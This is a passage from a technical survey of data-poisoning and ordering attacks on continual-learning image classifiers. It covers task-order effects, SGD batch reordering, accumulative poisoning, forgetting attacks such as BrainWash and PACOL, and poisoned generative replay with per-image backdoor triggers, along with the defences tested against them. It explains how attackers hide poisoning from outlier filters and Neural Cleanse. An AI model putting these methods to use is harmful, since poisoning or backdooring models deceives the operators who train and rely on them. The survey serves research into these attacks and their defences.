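After the first task, the model's weights are 2 away from the true ones, and all of the error is in the second weight, which the first task doesn't use. Each new task removes only the part of the error that affects predictions on its own input. A 10° step between tasks shortens the error by only 1.5% and rotates what remains by 10°. After nine steps the error is still 1.74 long, but it is now entirely in the first weight, where it harms the first task most.

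As with two tasks, the harm depends on partial overlap, so a harmful sequence needs new tasks that each partly overlap with the one before.

### Worst-case bounds

Evron and colleagues proved how much forgetting the order of tasks can cause in linear models of any size. They assume that one set of weights fits all the tasks exactly, that the inputs and those weights have bounded size, and that each task leaves some directions of the weights undetermined. The model starts at zero and trains on each task until it fits perfectly, with no protection against forgetting. They measure forgetting as the average squared error on the tasks seen so far, with a maximum of 1.

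In the table, $k$ is the number of training stages, $T$ the number of different tasks and $d$ the number of weights. Every task has rank $r$, so it determines $r$ directions and leaves $d-r$ free. The last column uses $k = 10{,}000$, $d-r = 5$ and, except in the first two rows, $T = 10$.

| Order | Worst-case forgetting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary, each task seen once | approaches 1, with a gap of order $1/\sqrt{k}$ at most | close to 1 |
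| Two tasks alternating | about $1/(2e(k-1))$ | 0.00002 |
| Three or more tasks in a fixed cycle | at least $T^2/(24ek)$, at most the smaller of $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ and $T^2(d-r)/(2k)$ | between 0.00015 and 0.025 |
| Random, with repeats | at most $9(d-r)/k$ on average | at most 0.0045 |

The sequence behind the first row resembles the ten-task example in that consecutive tasks are similar, which keeps the weights far from the joint solution. But most of its tasks also lie close to the first and nearly at right angles to the last, so the remaining error falls on almost all of them. The evenly spaced ten-task example does less harm. Its average loss is 1.52, half the loss on its first task, because the tasks near the end have little loss.

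Random orders have since gained a guarantee that does not depend on the number of weights. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, cite an upper bound of $13/\sqrt{k}$ on the expected loss after $k$ tasks, which holds even if the model sees each task only once. The bound is uninformative for the first 169 tasks, because the loss cannot exceed 1. Shuffling also requires the operator to have the tasks before training starts, which is often not the case in continual learning.

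An operator who can choose the task order may want to do better than random. Tsipory and colleagues studied a "greedy" rule that always picks the remaining task that would move the current weights furthest. It beat random orders on 50 simulated regression tasks, and a close variant that picks the task with the largest current error did about as well. Both rules also beat random orders on 50 binary classification tasks made from CIFAR-100, where only a linear layer on top of a pretrained network was trained.

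But the researchers also constructed collections of genuine tasks on which both rules fail. With $d-1$ tasks, each seen once, and $d$ at least 30, the final loss is at least $1/8 - 1/(4d)$, so it doesn't approach zero as the number of tasks grows. An attacker who knew the rule could in principle supply such a collection, and the operator's use of the rule would put it in the harmful order. Letting the furthest-move rule revisit tasks restores convergence, at a guaranteed rate of order $1/\sqrt[3]{k}$. Switching to a random order once the steps become small also avoids the failure.

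All these guarantees depend on one set of weights fitting every task, so they don't cover false labels that contradict an earlier task.

### Good and bad orders in neural networks

Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, derived two rules for ordering tasks from a linear model with randomly generated tasks. The least typical task should come first and the most typical last, and consecutive tasks should be dissimilar. In one of their examples, five tasks A to E form a chain in which each task is most similar to its neighbours. Learning them in the order A, B, C, D, E was consistently among the worst options, and A, E, C, D, B was among the best. The worst of the 120 possible orders produced about seven times as much error as the best.

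They then tested the rules on small networks with Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using five two-class tasks at a time. To estimate how similar two tasks were, they trained a network on each and measured how well it did on the other without further training. On all three datasets, both rules gave higher final average accuracy than their opposites and than random orders. An attacker could reverse the rules to lower accuracy. The similarity estimate needs only the inputs and outputs of one trained network per task, but it requires data from all the tasks in advance.

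A bad task order may look fine at first. In a simulation of tasks with tree-shaped similarity, one order did better than average early on but fell behind around the fourth task. An operator who checked only the early stages would have preferred it.

The evidence on similar neighbours is mixed. *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022) had already found that dissimilar neighbours often help, contrary to what its authors expected, but Tsipory and colleagues note that the differences were not always statistically significant. They also cite work in which similar neighbours did better, mostly when each task had its own model or the researchers changed the mix of classes within tasks.

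None of these experiments includes an attacker who picks the order of whole tasks for a deep continual learner. Li and Hiratani's experiments show that order matters in practice, but their networks were small, received the task's identity at test time and used no replay or elastic weight consolidation. Linear theory suggests that an attacker could push forgetting close to its maximum by ordering alone, but it assumes long sequences of specially constructed tasks. An attacker with ten ordinary tasks would probably do much less damage. The attacks that researchers have carried out reorder or alter the batches within a single task.

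### Reordering the batches

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks, updates the parameters on one small batch of examples at a time, on the assumption that the batches are random samples. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) describes attacks that violate this assumption. The attacker controls part of the data pipeline, such as the disk or the sampling software, but cannot see the model or change the data.

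During the first epoch, the attacker lets the data through unchanged, records it and trains a smaller substitute model on it. From then on, the attacker sorts the data by the substitute's loss, for example from low to high, and delivers it in that order. With learning rate $\eta$ and starting parameters $\theta_1$, the parameters after $N$ batches are approximately

$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j} g_j + \eta^2 \sum_{j}\sum_{k<j} H_j\, g_k ,$$

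where $g_j$ and $H_j$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch $j$, both taken at $\theta_1$. The first sum is the same in any order. The double sum depends on which batches come before which, and this is what the attacker exploits. The approximation holds for small total moves, so it is a poor guide to whole tasks trained to convergence.

Shumailov and colleagues compared reordering intact batches with reshuffling individual examples between batches. The table gives the range of best test accuracies, in per cent, across four sorting rules for batches of 32. AG News is a set of news texts to classify by topic. "Resampled" means that the pipeline forms new batches and randomly crops and rotates the images anew in every epoch.

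| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Batches reordered | 78.2–79.7 | 51.5–54.0 | 90.4–91.8 |
| Batches reordered, resampled | 89.4–90.3 | 72.4–74.9 | 90.1–91.0 |
| Examples reshuffled | 26.1–31.0 | 18.0–31.4 | 56.5–89.2 |
| Examples reshuffled, resampled | 10.6–35.2 | 56.6–62.4 | 49.7–88.5 |

Reordering intact batches has almost no effect once the pipeline resamples the data. Part of the original drop may therefore come from showing the network the same crops and rotations in every epoch, not from the order. Reshuffling examples across batches is much more damaging because it makes each batch unrepresentative, all easy or all hard. Without resampling, the reshuffled models did best in the first epoch, before the attack began, and the image models then stayed near random guessing for almost all later epochs.

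A short attack can also have a long effect. The researchers attacked a CIFAR-10 network only in epoch 10 and trained it normally afterwards. The worst order put a single class in each batch and held accuracy down for more than 90 epochs. Class-incremental learning has a similar order by design, since it trains the network on a few classes at a time. An operator can reshuffle the examples within a task, but can't mix them with examples from tasks that haven't arrived or whose data is gone.

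The same work includes a backdoor made from unaltered images. The attacker finds images whose combined gradient resembles that of images with the trigger, and feeds them to the model. With full access to the model, the best version of the attack caused 91% of test images with the trigger to be given the attacker's label, compared with over 99% when the attacker planted the trigger in the training data. Without access, the best result was 68%, and a second trigger, made of nine white lines, worked far worse. Because this attack selects and repeats examples, its success is not evidence of what order alone can do.

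### Quiet batches before a collapse

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, used sequence in another way. Their attacker does alter data, but spreads the alterations over many updates that barely affect accuracy. These updates make the model sensitive to one later batch, the trigger batch, which then causes a sudden collapse. (Unlike a backdoor trigger, it acts during training and needs no access to test inputs.)

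Let $g_{\text{val}}$ be the gradient of the loss on held-out validation data and $g_T$ the gradient on the trigger batch. One update on that batch with learning rate $\beta$ changes the validation loss by about $-\beta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_T$. In a normally trained model, the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, so the update lowers the validation loss. The attacker steers the parameters so that the gradients point in opposite directions and the same update raises the loss. Each altered batch should have a gradient similar to that of the clean batch, to preserve accuracy, while pushing $g_{\text{val}}$ and $g_T$ toward opposite directions.

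The most dramatic result comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices compute updates to a shared model and send them to a server. After normal training on CIFAR-10, the attacker altered the updates directly for 1,000 steps, and accuracy fell from 83.4% to 82.1%. A single step on an unaltered batch then reduced it to 27.7%. Without the 1,000 altered steps, a poisoned batch reduced accuracy only to 72.1%.

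An attacker who can only alter images does far less damage. In the online learning simulation, accuracy fell by 3 to 12 points at the final step when the attacker altered every image, depending on how strong the alterations were and whether the trigger batch was also poisoned. Some of the larger drops also relied on a higher momentum setting in the optimiser, which a data supplier wouldn't normally control. When the attacker could alter only 10% of each batch, the drop was 2 to 6 points. In all these experiments, the attacker could see the model's current parameters, and the data came from one unchanging task. The experiments show that a stable accuracy curve is weak evidence of safety, but they don't measure harm to earlier tasks.

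Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, limits the collapse. In the federated simulation, accuracy fell to 27.7% with a cap of 10, 69.5% with a cap of 1, and 81.0% with a cap of 0.1. However, tight caps also slow legitimate learning.

In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), Zhu, Guo and colleagues later showed how to detect the preparatory batches. They compare the current model's output on each incoming example with that of a copy saved some epochs earlier. Poisoned examples tend to show a larger difference because the attacker has tuned them to the current parameters. The defence then corrects the suspicious examples before training. This method would probably miss a pure ordering attack, which uses honest examples without such tuning.

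## Poisoned tasks that erase earlier ones

In a forgetting attack, the attacker alters the data of a new task so that learning it ruins an earlier one. Formally, the attacker looks for new data $D$ that solves

$$\max_{D}\; L_{\text{old}}\big(\theta(D)\big), \qquad \theta(D)=\arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{new}}(\theta; D),$$

where $L_{\text{old}}$ is the loss on the earlier task and $\theta(D)$ stands for the parameters that the victim reaches by training on $D$. An exact solution is out of reach for a deep network. Scoring a single candidate dataset takes a full training run, and working out how to improve it means differentiating through every step of that run. Practical attacks replace the problem with an easier one, and they differ a lot in how much the attacker has to know.

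### Old examples with wrong labels

In the simplest attack, the attacker mislabels genuine examples of the old task and mixes them into the new task's data. This requires examples of the old task and control over labels, but no optimisation or access to the model.

In *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (2022), Li and Ditzler used label flipping as a baseline for their own, subtler attack. Their network learned MNIST digits, then items of clothing, then another set of handwritten characters, with ten classes per task and one output layer shared by all three. When the attacker added mislabelled digits to both later tasks, at a 10% share, accuracy on the digits fell from 66.7% to 4.8% with EWC and from 66.0% to 3.8% with Synaptic Intelligence (SI), which differs from EWC mainly in how it estimates each parameter's importance. Accuracy on the third task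 changed by less than 2 percentage points in both cases.

Random guessing among ten classes would score about 10%. A network that scores 4% must still recognise the digits well enough to avoid the right answer, so label flipping does more to replace the old knowledge with a false rule than to erase it.

The attack works so well because there are no correctly labelled old examples to offset the mislabelled ones, as there would be in joint training. In the two-weight example, label flipping corresponds to a false target at 0°, where EWC's penalty can only produce a compromise between the true answer and the false one.

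An average over all tasks can hide much of the damage. Li and Ditzler also tested a stream of five tasks, each a different rotation of digits, and added mislabelled examples of the first rotation to each of the other four. With EWC, accuracy on the first rotation fell from 73.2% to 34.0%, but the average over the five tasks fell by less than 7 points, partly because accuracy on the second and third rotations rose.

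Label flipping has two practical weaknesses. Anyone who looks through the clothing data will find digits in it. The attack also works only if old and new tasks share output classes. If each task has its own output layer, the attacker can't attach an old task's label to an example in the new task's data.

### Noise aimed at one old task

In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) added noise to the new task's images without changing the labels. Their attacker knows the training data of every task, the model before it trains on the new task, and the continual learning method.

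The attacker trains a small network that takes a clean image and produces noise of at most 0.2 per pixel. Training alternates between two steps. First, a temporary copy of the victim learns the noisy data with the victim's own method, and the attacker records its parameters along the way. Then, from each recorded point, the attacker simulates one more update and adjusts the noise generator to maximise

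$$L_{\text{target}} \;-\; \sum_{i} L_{\text{change},\,i} ,$$

both measured after that update. The first term is the loss on the target task. The second covers the other old tasks and measures how far the model's outputs have drifted from those of the original model. Learning without Forgetting uses the same kind of penalty to protect old tasks, but here it serves to keep the damage in one place.

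The main test used permuted MNIST, in which every task contains the same digits with the pixels shuffled into a different fixed order. The attacker poisoned the last of five tasks. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| | Clean | Random noise | Attack on task 1 | Attack on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC: task 1 | 90.3 | 86.6 | **60.1** | 90.5 |
| EWC: task 2 | 94.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 | **56.3** |
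| EWC: task 5 (poisoned) | 97.0 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| SI: task 1 | 91.0 | 91.5 | **51.9** | 85.8 |
| SI: task 2 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 93.6 | **56.2** |
| SI: task 5 (poisoned) | 97.2 | 96.5 | 95.9 | 96.2 |

Accuracy falls by 30 to 40 points on the target task and by about 1 point on the current task. No other attack in this research comes closer to being both hidden and targeted. The penalty on drift reduces the damage to other old tasks. When the attacker targeted one task under EWC, accuracy on the three other old tasks fell by an average of 7.2 points without the penalty and 2.0 points with it, compared with 1.3 points for clean data.

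The result doesn't carry over to digit pairs. There the attack lowered EWC's accuracy on task 1 only from 43.2% to 38.3%, and random noise alone lowered it to 41.3%. EWC had already forgotten most of the earlier pairs on clean data (accuracy on task 3 was 12.5%), so the attacker had little to destroy. The effects on other tasks were erratic. Under SI, attacking either of the first two tasks raised accuracy on task 3 from 30% to 42%. Han and colleagues attribute this to the shapes that digits share, such as those of 3 and 8. Shuffling the pixels removes most of this overlap, which probably makes it unusually easy to attack one task in permuted MNIST without affecting the rest. Han and colleagues report no error ranges.

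They argue that the attack is stealthy because a regularisation-based method keeps no old data, so the operator sees only the accuracy on the current task. But an operator could still set aside a few test images from earlier tasks. Even 100 from task 1 would reveal a drop from 90% to 60%.

### Imitating the effect of a wrong label

Li and Ditzler's own attack tries to get the effect of label flipping without old images or wrong labels in the data. Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, developed it further. (The first author is the same person, under a different spelling.)

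Suppose the new task's data contains old images $X_{\text{old}}$ with wrong labels $Y_{\text{wrong}}$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then gives

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(X_{\text{new}}, Y_{\text{new}}) - \eta\,\nabla L(X_{\text{old}}, Y_{\text{wrong}}) .$$

The last term does the harm, and the model has no way of knowing which images it came from. The attacker therefore alters some of the new task's images, with their correct labels, until they produce nearly the same gradient:

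$$\nabla L(X_{\text{altered}}, Y_{\text{new}}) \approx \nabla L(X_{\text{old}}, Y_{\text{wrong}}) .$$

This is the trick behind the backdoor of Shumailov and colleagues, except that they searched for suitable unaltered images instead of making them. It replaces the two-level problem with a simple distance between two gradients. The attacker needs the model's parameters, examples of the target task and the new task's data, but not EWC's importance values. (Versions that used a substitute model did almost as much damage.)

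The 2022 attack matched gradients at a single set of parameters. PACOL makes 40 small changes to the pixels, trains a copy of the model on the result, and repeats this 10 or 15 times, so that the images remain effective as the victim's parameters change. The noise stays within 10% of the pixel range in the tests on regularisation-based methods and about 6% in the tests on generative replay.

The table shows percentage accuracy on the first of five tasks when 3% of the examples in the last two are poisoned.

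| Tasks | Method | Clean | Label flipping | PACOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in five rotations | EWC | 63.2 | 41.1 | 58.2 |
| Digits in five rotations | SI | 54.5 | 29.5 | 49.3 |
| Digits in five rotations | Generative replay | 93.3 | 22.4 | 84.7 |
| Digit pairs | Generative replay | 87.1 | 8.9 | 68.0 |
| House-number pairs | Generative replay | 71.0 | 20.1 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10 pairs | Generative replay | 78.3 | 71.9 | 76.3 |

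PACOL lowers accuracy on the first task by 2 to 19 points, while label flipping lowers it by 6 to 78. PACOL is probably so much weaker because its small changes to new images can reproduce the harmful gradient only roughly, and only near the parameters that the attacker tried. When 1% of the data is poisoned, PACOL's effect on the regularisation-based methods is within the error ranges. The attack can hardly be called a success on CIFAR-10, where poisoning even 5% of the data lowers accuracy by only 2.7 points. Neither paper compares its attack with random noise of the same size, so some of these small losses may not come from gradient matching.

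Generative replay does worse than EWC under label flipping. This surprised Liu and Ditzler, who had expected the replayed examples to act as a correct memory. Replay may do worse because EWC's penalty slows all learning, including learning from false examples. But the replay experiments also used a different network, which could explain some of the difference.

A larger share of poisoned data does more harm. In the 2022 experiment with digits, clothing and characters, poisoning 15% of both later tasks lowered EWC's accuracy on the digits from 66.7% to 53.3%. (The results for a 20% share are identical for EWC and one of its variants, down to the error ranges on all three tasks, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake.)

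In return, PACOL gains stealth, which Liu and Ditzler tested with standard outlier filters. They poisoned 1% of a task and let each filter remove 5% of it. On a subset of digits, a filter that removes the images furthest from their class average caught 98.5% of the mislabelled examples but only 7.8% of PACOL's. Removing images at random would have caught 5%. The results were less clear on CIFAR-10, the only set of ordinary photographs. One of the four filters, which learns a boundary around normal examples and was applied to the network's features, caught 58% of PACOL's images there and 53% of the mislabelled ones. The attack also did little harm on that dataset.

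### BrainWash: recovering the old data from the model

PACOL and the attack by Han and colleagues both need examples of the old task, and the attacker may have no more access to them than the operator does. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2024), an indiscriminate attack, removes this requirement. The attacker has the model's current parameters and the next task's data, but has no old data and doesn't know which continual learning method the victim uses. Pawlak and colleagues object that access to the model during training is unrealistic.

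The attack starts with model inversion, a way of reconstructing typical training examples from a trained model. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the layers that all tasks share and $\psi_t$ those of task $t$'s own output layer. To imitate examples of an old class $\hat y$, the attacker adjusts the pixels of artificial images $\hat x$ to minimise

$$L(\hat x, \hat y;\, \theta, \psi_t) \;+\; R_{\text{image}}(\hat x) \;+\; \alpha\, R_{\text{stats}}(\hat x) .$$

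The first term makes the model assign the images to the chosen class. Many meaningless patterns would satisfy this term, so $R_{\text{image}}$ penalises jagged images and extreme pixel values. Many image networks have batch normalisation layers, which store a running mean and variance of the activations seen in training. The last term, $R_{\text{stats}}$, pushes the artificial images to produce activations with a similar mean and variance.

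The attacker then chooses noise $\delta_i$ for each image $x_i$ of the new task $T$, which has label $y_i$. This is a two-level problem. The lower level predicts what the victim will learn from the noisy data:

$$\theta(\delta),\, \psi_T(\delta) \;=\; \arg\min_{\theta,\,\psi_T} \sum_i L(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta, \psi_T) .$$

The upper level picks the noise that makes the resulting model worst on the reconstructed old examples $\hat x_{t,j}$:

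$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_{t<T}\sum_j L\big(\hat x_{t,j},\, \hat y_{t,j};\, \theta(\delta), \psi_t\big), \qquad |\delta_i| < \varepsilon \text{ in every pixel.}$$

The lower level is ordinary training with no protection against forgetting. The attacker doesn't know the victim's real method and so can't simulate it, but hopes that noise that harms an unprotected model will also harm a protected one.

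This first version is the "reckless" attacker, who doesn't care whether the model learns the new task. If the operator checks accuracy on that task, a failure there gives the attack away. The "cautious" attacker therefore subtracts the loss on clean images of the current task from the upper-level objective:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_{t<T}\sum_j L\big(\hat x_{t,j},\, \hat y_{t,j};\, \theta(\delta), \psi_t\big) \;-\; \eta \sum_i L\big(x_i,\, y_i;\, \theta(\delta), \psi_T(\delta)\big) .$$

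The weight $\eta$ (here not a learning rate) sets how much the attacker values current accuracy.

Neither version can be solved as written, so the attacker replaces the victim's entire training run with a single gradient step, $\theta' = \theta - \alpha\, g(\delta)$, where $g(\delta)$ is the gradient on the noisy data and $\alpha$ is now the step size. The attacker computes how each pixel affects the old loss after that step and adjusts the noise. The attacker then returns to the original $\theta$ with a new random output layer for task $T$ and repeats the process.

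The noise can make this step harmful in two ways, according to the second-order expansion of the old loss. It can make the new task's gradient oppose the old task's, as in the attack of Pang and colleagues, or it can send the step along directions in which the old loss curves steeply. But the real victim takes thousands of steps, and the method doesn't guarantee that the effect of the first one lasts, so this has to be tested empirically.

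### What BrainWash achieves

The main experiments used a ResNet-18, a common image network, and five regularisation-based methods. One dataset was CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes each, with the last task poisoned. For EWC, the table gives BWT and accuracy on clean images of the last task.

| Last task's data | BWT, noise bound 0.1 | Accuracy (%), bound 0.1 | BWT, noise bound 0.3 | Accuracy (%), bound 0.3 |
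|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −5.2 | 68.3 | −5.2 | 68.3 |
| Uniform random noise | −5.1 | 67.0 | −12.2 | 57.5 |
| Cautious attack | −9.5 | 58.8 | −24.7 | 42.2 |
| Reckless attack | −12.6 | 51.0 | −29.1 | 25.5 |

At the larger bound, the reckless attack made the nine earlier tasks lose an extra 24 points each on average, and the cautious attack 19.5. Random noise accounted for 7 of those points. Across all 15 combinations of method and dataset, uniform noise caused a median of 45% as much extra forgetting as the cautious attack. With one method, Riemannian Walk, the noise sometimes did more harm than the attack. On CIFAR-100, for example, BWT was −25.5 with random noise and −21.6 with the reckless attack.

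Even this control may make BrainWash look more effective than it is. Values drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ are mostly well inside the bound, whereas optimised noise tends to end up close to it. Noise exactly at the bound has three times the average squared size of uniform noise. Random noise of the same size as the attacker's would be a fairer comparison.

The results at the smaller bound are less dramatic but more convincing, because uniform noise of 0.1 changed BWT by less than 3 points in all 15 combinations. The additional forgetting must therefore come mostly from the optimisation. The cautious attack added between 1 and 19 points of forgetting. On miniImageNet, a set of somewhat larger photographs, EWC's BWT fell from −3.9 to −15.0 with the cautious attack and to −23.1 with the reckless one.

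Other kinds of poisoning cause forgetting too. Abbasi and colleagues tried three existing attacks unrelated to continual learning on the same EWC model. MetaPoison, whose one-step approximation they had borrowed, gave a BWT of −22.9 and a current accuracy of 35.3%. "Unlearnable examples", noise designed to stop a model from learning anything useful from the data, gave −21.4 and 3.7%. MetaPoison thus caused about three quarters as much extra forgetting as the reckless attack, without targeting old tasks. The cautious attack beats MetaPoison by only 2 points of BWT and 7 points of accuracy.

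The experiments on individual parts of the attack also used EWC on CIFAR-100. Forgetting was 5.2 points with clean data, and the attack raised it to 28.8 with reconstructed old images and 28.2 with real ones. In this setting, an attacker who has the model therefore gains nothing by also stealing the old data. Reconstruction without the extra penalties on the images gave 23.6 points, so even rough imitations produce most of the effect.

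Forgetting increased with both the size of the noise and the share of the task's images that carried it. Abbasi and colleagues report substantial forgetting even when the attacker poisons a small part of the task. They give the amount poisoned as a percentage of all the data in the sequence, which understates the share of the task that is poisoned. In their five-task experiment, "20%" means every image in the last task and "2%" means a tenth of them.

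They also split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks and poisoned the 10th, 15th or 20th. Average forgetting was 17.5, 14.6 and 14.0 points, compared with about 1 to 2 on clean data. The average covers 9 old tasks in the first case and 19 in the last, and the extra forgetting summed over all old tasks is about 145, 174 and 226 points. A single poisoned task of constant size therefore does more total damage when the model has already learned more tasks. They conclude instead that the attack weakens because the poisoned task is a shrinking part of the whole, but the model is no longer training on the earlier data.

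The attack also worked on a RegNet, though less well than on ResNet-18. With ANCL, one of the more recent methods, BWT fell from −7.0 to −17.6 on the RegNet, compared with −0.1 to −30.4 on ResNet-18. Replay also reduces the effect. In the class-incremental scenario, two methods with a buffer of 1,000 stored examples lost an extra 4 to 7 points of BWT, or 7 to 9 if the attacker could read the buffer. Current accuracy still fell by 17 to 25 points. A heavier EWC penalty helped the victim only slightly.

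### Where the damage sits

In the main experiments, each task has its own output layer, and training on task $T$ does not change the output layers of old tasks. The lost accuracy must therefore come from changes in the shared features, as in the experiment of Ramasesh and colleagues.

The poisoned model may still contain the old information. After a clean task caused forgetting in Ramasesh and colleagues' networks, a new classifier recovered most of what had been lost. Abbasi and colleagues report no such test, so "forgetting" here means that the existing model gives wrong answers. An operator with some labelled old data might be able to repair it with little effort.

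Batch normalisation may also explain part of the effect of random noise. If its running statistics keep updating during the poisoned task, they come to reflect noisy images, and the network then uses them to normalise clean images from old tasks. EWC's penalty wouldn't prevent this, because it covers only the parameters that gradient descent changes. The published experiments don't separate the effect of the altered statistics from that of changes in the weights. If the statistics do contribute, restoring the old ones would undo some of the damage.

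### How hidden the attack is

BrainWash leaves the labels correct, and Abbasi and colleagues say that the bound on the noise keeps it inconspicuous. On pixel values between 0 and 1, a bound of 0.3 lets every pixel change by up to 30% of the full range, enough to turn mid-grey into dark or light grey. This bound is nearly five times the limit PACOL used on photographs, and a person looking at the images would very probably see the noise. It is harder to judge whether they would see it at a bound of 0.1. Abbasi and colleagues don't test whether people or filters notice the noise at either level, though they acknowledge that stronger noise could expose the attack.

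A drop in accuracy on the current task is the other sign of an attack. At the larger bound, the cautious attack lowers this accuracy from 68.3% to 42.2% on CIFAR-100 with EWC, a large drop for an attack meant to be cautious. On Tiny ImageNet, split into 20 tasks of ten classes each, the same attack lowers it from 53.0% to 11.6%, close to chance. The reckless attack left it slightly higher there, at 16.2%.

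The two versions of the attack often fail to behave as intended. The reckless attacker maximises only forgetting, so an exact solution would always cause at least as much forgetting on the reconstructed data as the cautious attack. In 9 of the 30 comparisons, the cautious attack caused more. The one-step approximation or variation between runs could be responsible. The paper gives no error ranges, but the variation seems large, since in one case adding random noise to the last task raised accuracy on it by 7 points.

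The strongest evidence that the attack can be stealthy comes from Riemannian Walk on Tiny ImageNet at the smaller bound. The cautious attack lowered BWT from −14.1 to −25.9, while current accuracy fell only from 40.6% to 38.8%. Because results appear to vary between runs, this single result is suggestive at most.

An operator may also find a drop in accuracy on the new task harder to spot than these tables suggest, because there may be no earlier figure to compare it with. The tables use clean test images, but the operator's validation images may carry the attacker's noise if they come from the same supplier as the training images. A model trained on noisy images could score better on noisy validation images than on clean ones. Checking accuracy on the new task is a reliable safeguard only if the test data comes from a different source.

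An attacker can also delay the harm, which avoids the conflict between damaging old tasks and learning the new one. In *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023) keep accuracy on the poisoned task high while the system is training on it. The damage appears later, when a generative model replays that task.

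## Attacks through replay and hidden triggers

The poisoned tasks described so far do their damage while the model trains on them, so an operator who tests the old tasks right afterwards can see it. A backdoor lets the attacker avoid this, because accuracy on images without the trigger stays high. What happens to an old task later depends on the attack:

| Outcome | Ordinary images from the old task | Images with the trigger |
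|---|---|---|
| Delayed forgetting | right until the next task begins, then wrong | not needed at test time |
| False memory | right | wrong, in the way the attacker chose |
| Persistent backdoor | right | wrong, even after several clean tasks |

### Forgetting that arrives one task late

In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the victim uses generative replay to protect old tasks. For each task, it trains a separate generator that produces an image for a given label. When a new task arrives, the classifier trains on the new data together with labelled images from all the old generators. The attacker can alter part of each task's data but cannot access the victim's classifier or generators, so it trains substitutes for them and uses these to design the poison.

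To poison the data, a small network computes a separate trigger for each image, changing up to 5% of the image's pixels. In the main experiments, 25% of a task's images carry their own trigger and a wrong label. Another 15% carry a trigger computed for a different image and keep the right label, which trains the classifier to respond to a trigger only on the image it was made for.

Suppose that some images of a 0 carry a trigger and the label 1. Only the trigger distinguishes them from correctly labelled zeros, so the classifier learns to associate the wrong label with the trigger and still recognises ordinary zeros. The generator trains on the same data. It learns roughly what the images under each label look like, but it fails to reproduce a trigger that depends on the details of each image. Given the label 1, it therefore sometimes produces a 0 without a working trigger. When the next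 task begins, the classifier trains on these generated images and their labels. Without the trigger to distinguish the mislabelled zeros, it starts to get ordinary zeros wrong. By then the operator no longer has the original data.

The attack would fail if the generator copied its training data perfectly. The replayed images would keep their triggers, so the new classifier would have the same backdoor as the old one and the same high accuracy on ordinary images.

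Kang and colleagues tested whether generators lose these triggers. They trained a generator on digits, 90% of which carried an input-dependent trigger, and a detector with 97% accuracy found the trigger in only 40% of the generated images. When the trigger was a fixed white square, its share in the generated images nearly matched its share in the training data. When they trained a new classifier on generated images, the white square still worked every time, but the input-dependent triggers never did. Random variation alone doesn't cause this loss, since a generator easily reproduced squares, triangles and circles in random colours and positions.

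The wrong labels did survive. A classifier trained on clean digits judged 24% of the image-label pairs from the poisoned generators to be wrong, close to the 25% in the training data. (Some of these may just be badly drawn digits, as the paper gives no comparable figure for clean generators.)

### How much the task loses

On digit pairs under the attack, the classifier's accuracy on each task reached nearly 100% during training on that task, then fell to around 25% after the next task began. Accuracy stayed high with clean replay and fell to 0% without replay. On CIFAR-10 pairs, the attack reduced accuracy on past tasks to 0%, eliminating the benefit of replay.

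The clearest figures come from a network that learned to classify clothing and then digits. Its final accuracy on clothing was 66% with clean replay, 17% with poisoned replay and 14% with no replay. With a different type of generator, accuracy with poisoned replay was 27%. The attack also worked on permuted MNIST and on ten pairs of handwritten characters. This brings the total to five datasets, although the paper's abstract gives the number as four.

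The attack needs a lot of poisoned data. On digit pairs, accuracy on past tasks was still about 30% when the share of mislabelled images was cut from 25% to 15%, but it stayed above 70% at 5%. In another experiment with 5% mislabelled images, the attacker used a substitute classifier whose architecture differed from the victim's, and accuracy on past tasks fell from 90% to 35%. It is strange that an attacker who knew less did so much more damage. The results may vary a lot between runs, or some other difference between the two set-ups may explain the gap.

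As a baseline, Kang and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels without adding triggers. From the second task on, accuracy on the current task fell below 20%, which an operator would have noticed immediately. The size of this drop is surprising, because a network trained on data with three quarters of the labels correct would normally learn the majority label. Mislabelled examples replayed from the first task may have added to the damage. The forgetting in the main result is surprising for the same reason, since only about a quarter of the replayed pairs were wrong. The poisoned generators also produced noisier images, which may have contributed to the forgetting.

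### Defences against poisoned replay

Kang and colleagues tested one defence, an outlier filter called a ν-SVM, applied to the network's features for the replayed images. They set it to remove roughly 15%, 25% or 35% of the images, but accuracy on past digit tasks still fell below 50%, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell almost to 0%. The same filter easily caught clean images with flipped labels. The researchers argue that remnants of the triggers turn into noise, which makes the mislabelled images harder to separate from the rest.

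In preliminary tests, they found that Neural Cleanse, a second well-known defence, easily dealt with fixed triggers. They did not run it against the finished attack, and rely instead on earlier experiments by the inventors of input-dependent triggers. Neural Cleanse searches for a single pattern that makes the model assign every image to one class, and no such pattern exists if each trigger works on only one image.

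A simpler change that might stop the attack is to have the old classifier label the generated images, as many versions of generative replay do. In this system, the generator supplies both the image and its label. The old classifier is accurate on images without a trigger, so it would probably correct most of the wrong labels, though the paper does not test this. An operator could also inspect the generated images, since the poisoned generators often produced digits that didn't match their labels.

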